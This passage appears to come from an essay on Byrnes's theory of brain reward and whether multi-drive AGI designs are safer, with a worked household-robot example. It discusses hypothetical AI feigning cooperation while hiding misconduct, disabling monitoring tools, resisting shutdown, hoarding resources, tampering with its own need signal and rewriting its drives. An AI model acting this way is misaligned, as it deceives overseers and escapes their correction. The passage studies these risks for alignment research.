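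This arrangement offers another explanation for why the rats approached the salt lever as soon as they lacked salt. The valence predictor had learned from unpleasant experience, so its estimate was low. But a different predictor predicted a salty taste, and the Steering Subsystem, which can detect a lack of salt, overrode the low estimate. Like the explanation based on reward bases, this one requires the rats to have had a predictor for salt before they ever needed any.

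Byrnes's account has a single number in two of the four places where a learner can hold one number or a list. The choice between thoughts depends on one number, the valence, and the reward that trains the general system is also one number, although it has many components. The learned predictions form a long list, and each predictor learns from its own error. Most of these predictors are similar to Horde's demons, which predict a signal without pursuing it, rather than critics with rewards of their own.

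The division into two subsystems has some anatomical support. Chen and Macosko (2026) describe recent atlases of the mouse brain in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article that has not been peer reviewed. In these atlases, the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a smaller set many times. They argue that a learning system can grow by copying the same units, whereas every innate reflex or drive needs its own circuit. They also cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of these deep cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous.

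Chen and Macosko call the Steering Subsystem a "high-dimensional" reward function and describe a long list of contingencies that it covers. This doesn't imply that the brain's reward is a vector, because a function with hundreds of inputs can still produce one number. They also call the subsystem an arbiter that translates competing pressures into pleasure, pain and drive, which leaves the number of outputs open. Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but thinks it "far from validated in its details". He points to the fruit fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron as a sign that a brain can train many predictors at once.

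### Three kinds of dopamine signal

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), Byrnes tried to match ideas like these to bursts of dopamine. He compared the possible signals to the ways a teacher can mark an exam:

- An overall grade corresponds to the ordinary reward prediction error, which reflects how well things are going for the whole animal.
- A grade for each section corresponds to a local reward, which tells one part of the brain how well it is doing its own job. His best example is the songbird's separate error signal for song.
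- The correct answer to a question corresponds to supervised learning. After something hits an animal on the head, the brainstem can signal that a particular circuit should have triggered a flinch a moment earlier.

Byrnes gave a practical reason for local rewards. If a pilot and a gunner on the same ship learn only from the outcome of the whole battle, the gunner sometimes gets credit for the pilot's good flying. Scoring them separately removes that noise, so both learn faster. The ship still has one aim, so local rewards are different from competing drives.

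He also applied the idea to the tail of the striatum, where dopamine rises when bad things happen, and suggested that this region helps to choose what the animal looks at. Noticing a lion in the grass is a bad outcome for the system that plans what to do next but a success for the one that directs the eyes, which would explain why the same event can raise dopamine in the tail and lower it elsewhere. However, he expected attention to be reinforced for finding exciting things as well as dangerous ones, and the tail neurons barely respond to reward. Mice without tail dopamine were also bolder near the charging monster, though they almost certainly noticed it.

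In January 2023, Byrnes added a warning to the post that it contained important errors. He later commented that practically everything in it about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, and that he couldn't remember why he had believed its explanation of reward prediction errors, which denied that any part of the brain uses temporal-difference learning. He still mostly stands by his arguments that a brain might benefit from supervised signals and from more than one reward. Those arguments are about what would be useful to a brain, so they can't establish what particular dopamine neurons do.

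### Keeping the components of reward apart

Earlier in 2021, in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes had proposed a way to build several rewards into an AGI. He saw two problems with using a single value. One is that if an AGI has a thought that might be part of a plan to disable the tools that monitor it, we can tell from the value that the AGI rates the thought highly, but not why.

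The other fault is that values adjust slowly when the designers change the reward. Byrnes imagines someone who suddenly stops caring whether admired people respect him. He would stop telling jokes after a few evenings when the laughter no longer pleased him. But if he had become a football fan only to fit in with his friends, he might keep watching matches much longer, because that habit is less directly tied to the lost reward. Such a delay could be dangerous in an AGI whose reward had turned out to be harmful.

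His remedy is to give the learner each component of the reward separately. The critic has one output for each component, and the agent adds up the outputs when it compares options. The actor still learns from the sum of the errors. With equal weights, the agent behaves just as it would with a single reward, but its designers can see which component makes a plan attractive. They can set a component's weight to zero, or replace the sum with another rule, such as acting only if the plan scores well on every component. Byrnes estimated that the extra outputs would add only a few percent to the computation, because they share the rest of the network. A separate actor for each component would multiply the computation several times over.

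In August 2021 he added that the brain seems to do roughly the same thing. Commenters had told him about successor features, which already did much of what he wanted.

The change would be less immediate than Byrnes hoped because, as in reward bases, the remaining critics would still undervalue routes that the agent had not been taking. An agent that plans with a good model of its surroundings could work out a new route in advance. One commenter argued that such model-based agents adjust instantly anyway. Byrnes did not quite agree, because the term "model-based" covers many different designs.

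### Three views of how drives combine

Byrnes thinks the brain's main reward combines many drives into one number. Someone deciding between the sofa and the gym, he argues, has to weigh comfort, health and pride against each other, and a single reward signal is the only solution he has heard that makes sense to him. He makes the same point about a bacterium that has to avoid toxins and find food. It swims straight while things improve and turns at random more often when they get worse, which seems to require one measure of how things are going.

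Byrnes thinks innate drives underlie even apparent conflicts between reason and instinct. For example, he attributes a hunger striker's wish for freedom to innate drives, probably social instincts, just as he does the wish to eat. The two wishes conflict as hunger and sleepiness do, and neither belongs to a separate agent inside the person.

An agent can choose between actions without putting all its goals on one scale. For example, a bacterium could always reach a decision by turning whenever toxins were increasing and using the food level only when they weren't.

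A second group of researchers would keep the predictions separate until the agent chooses. Millidge and colleagues propose this for animals and Byrnes for AGI, while Vamplew and colleagues argue for multi-objective agents in general. The best argument for this approach is that the agent can adapt when needs or priorities change. But if it adds up the predictions using fixed weights, it should make the same choices as an agent with a single reward, so its behaviour in stable conditions would not reveal which kind it was.

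The third view is that an agent's motives are separate learners that compete. The modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues, with one learner for each need, are a simple engineered version. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, describes a similar outcome in an agent trained on a single reward. It holds that reward strengthens whatever mental activity led up to it in that particular situation. A robot that earns approval by joking in the kitchen and by mending things in the workshop may acquire a separate urge for each room, without ever forming a general wish for approval. Shard theorists call such context-dependent influences shards, and the agent's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strong each one is.

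Shard theory's best argument is that training strengthens connections and does not install a goal of obtaining reward. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope contrasted building an intelligent agent through deep learning with explicitly searching for the best action, which he said hardly existed as an alternative. Shard theory has more trouble explaining why one urge prevails over another. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 proposal suggested that the regulation of bodily needs determines this, making food matter when the animal is hungry and company when it is lonely.

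Deleting a reward would help distinguish the three designs. If the designers removed the approval reward, a robot with one critic should gradually lose interest in jokes and repairs, starting with whatever came just before the reward. A robot with separate critics should lose interest in both at once, apart from the problem with unexplored routes. In a robot with shards, each urge should fade only when the robot is in the room that triggers it, so a robot that stayed out of the workshop for a year might start mending things when it returned.

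### Which drives an AGI would get

An AGI would not automatically have human drives, because its designers would write the reward function. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence, but that hunger, disgust and the social instincts are not. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but understand the world well. Designers could also add drives that no animal has, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. He expects the first AGIs to combine curiosity with whatever drives their designers add, and to lack social instincts unless someone works out how those instincts operate.

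He also suspects that an AGI needs a curiosity drive only early in training. Once it knows a lot, it can seek out surprises because doing so has helped it design better solar cells. The same system could therefore start with several drives and end up with one objective.

Byrnes's recent writing is mostly about what the reward function should contain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks how the human reward function leads people, at least sometimes, to be compassionate and follow norms, in the hope that the answer will help with AGI. He describes one candidate, which he calls Approval Reward, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). It makes one person feel good when another seems to feel good, and it is strongest when the two are attending to each other. Byrnes returned to the idea in *Notes on technical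 alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), where he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too.

### A robot with three drives

Suppose a household robot has drives for novelty, approval and energy, and 12 hours a day to spend on them. An hour of exploring yields 3 units of novelty, an hour with people 2 units of approval, and an hour on the charger 1 unit of energy. The robot must charge for at least three hours a day or it stops working.

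If the reward is a plain sum, the robot does best by spending every spare hour exploring. It explores for nine hours and charges for three, which scores 9 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 30. An even split of four hours each would score 24. The robot would charge for three hours even if it had no energy drive, because it can't explore with a flat battery. Approval doesn't help the robot do anything else, so it gets no time. Raising the weight on approval would not produce a balance, because once an hour with people counted for more than an hour of exploring, the robot would spend all nine spare hours with people.

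Byrnes has suggested that a single reward can still make an agent divide its time, if each drive has diminishing returns. One such rule uses logarithms of the day's totals:

score = log(1 + novelty) + log(1 + approval) + log(1 + energy)

The robot scores highest when a little more time on any of the three activities would add the same amount to its score. That happens at about 4.3 hours exploring, 4.1 hours with people and 3.6 hours on the charger.

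| Reward | Exploring | With people | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Logarithms of daily totals | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Logarithms, with novelty ten times as plentiful | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Logarithms, with 20 times the weight on curiosity | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Logarithms of each hour's reward, then added up | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Logarithms keep the drives balanced when one becomes much easier to satisfy. If the robot finds a source of novelty that gives 30 units an hour instead of 3, it explores for only about 12 minutes more. Logarithms protect much less against a badly chosen weight. If curiosity is weighted more than about 19 times as heavily as the other drives, the robot spends no time seeking approval and keeps the same timetable as under the plain sum.

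In the last row, the designer scores each hour separately instead of using running totals. An hour of exploring then scores 1.39, an hour with people 1.10 and an hour of charging 0.69, so exploring always scores highest.

### Whether several drives would make an AGI safer

Byrnes's 2021 proposal rests partly on the claim that separate components are easier to inspect. Engineers have used separate predictions for this purpose. A commenter on his post cites OpenAI Five, a program for playing the video game Dota 2 that made additional predictions mostly for diagnosis. The separate predictors in Ms. Pac-Man likewise let researchers see that the ghosts were outweighing everything else.

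But the components show which reward an agent expects, not how it plans to get it. A robot would show a high approval value whether it expected approval for a good repair or for hiding a bad one. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they do not depend on what the agent is thinking. He argues that all such functions would eventually lead an AI to feign cooperation while looking for chances to misbehave, and he thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is of this type. If he is right, extra components won't help as long as they all depend only on visible behaviour, because a robot that hid its misconduct well would score highly on approval, obedience and honesty alike. His argument concerns future systems, and experiments on present agents can't settle it.

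Another claim is that an AGI with several drives would avoid extreme behaviour because the drives would limit one another. Earlier work on low-impact agents limits a single objective with a safety objective, whereas Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose a range of objectives that constrain one another. They suggest, among other things, giving an AI a separate objective for each person's preferences. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising a scalar reward makes harmful outcomes from an AGI much more likely.

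The household robot shows a gap in this argument. It divides its day evenly but still wants more of everything. A second body and another 12 hours would raise its best score from 6.4 to 8.3. Diminishing returns make extra resources less valuable but not worthless, so a powerful agent with balanced drives could still have a reason to take over the whole street.

Set points, like those in homeostatic reinforcement learning, would do more, because the robot gains nothing from extra novelty or energy once every level is where it should be. It could still gain from keeping the levels there, for example by hoarding chargers or preventing anyone from switching it off. How much this matters depends on how heavily the designers penalise small risks.

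Some experiments with small simulated agents are relevant to this claim. The modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues show that balance is achievable, but they had no opportunity to do anything dangerous. The agent that kept tampering with one of its need signals shows that limiting the reward does not guarantee restraint.

A common objection to competing drives is that they make behaviour harder to predict. The robot that explores whenever it passes an open door and talks whenever it hears voices has no fixed timetable, because what it does depends on what happens in the house. Byrnes's hunger striker is also hard to predict. The wish for freedom can lead the striker to plan ahead, for example by making a public promise, while hunger mostly can't. Someone who knew only how strong the two drives were at each moment might therefore predict the wrong winner.

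Some experiments support the objection. The unwanted skull-jumping in Montezuma's Revenge and the excessive avoidance of ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man both came from how the rewards combined. But the researchers could trace each surprise to a particular component and, in Ms. Pac-Man, correct it by changing the weights, which would have been harder with one undivided reward. The experiments therefore suggest that having several drives makes a system's behavior harder to predict but easier to diagnose afterwards. They provide little evidence about a system that could conceal what it was doing.

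The hardest case is an agent that can redesign itself. In Byrnes's account, nothing prevents the Learning Subsystem from thinking of altering the Steering Subsystem, and the Steering Subsystem would approve the thought if the predictions attached to it were favourable enough. He also expects an AGI to notice when its preferences conflict and to resolve the conflicts, as thoughtful people do. The agent might therefore resolve conflicts between its drives differently from how its designer had balanced them.

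One reply is that an agent judges any change by its current drives, so it has a reason to keep them. Whether that reply works depends on how the drives combine. Suppose the household robot considers deleting its approval drive and dividing the 12 hours between exploring and charging. The change would lower its current score, which still counts approval, from 6.4 to 4.9. If the robot decides by that score, it refuses.

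Suppose instead that curiosity, approval and energy are three separate learners, and that any two can outvote the third. Curiosity and energy together score 4.2 under the present timetable and would score 4.9 without approval, so they would vote to delete it. With separate drives, the designers would therefore need to decide how the agent settles conflicts over its own design as well as over its timetable.

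Nobody can yet test this directly, because the test would require an agent that understood its own reward system well enough to change it. The nearest evidence is the simulated agent that tampered with its own need signal, but it learned to do so by trial and error, without that understanding.
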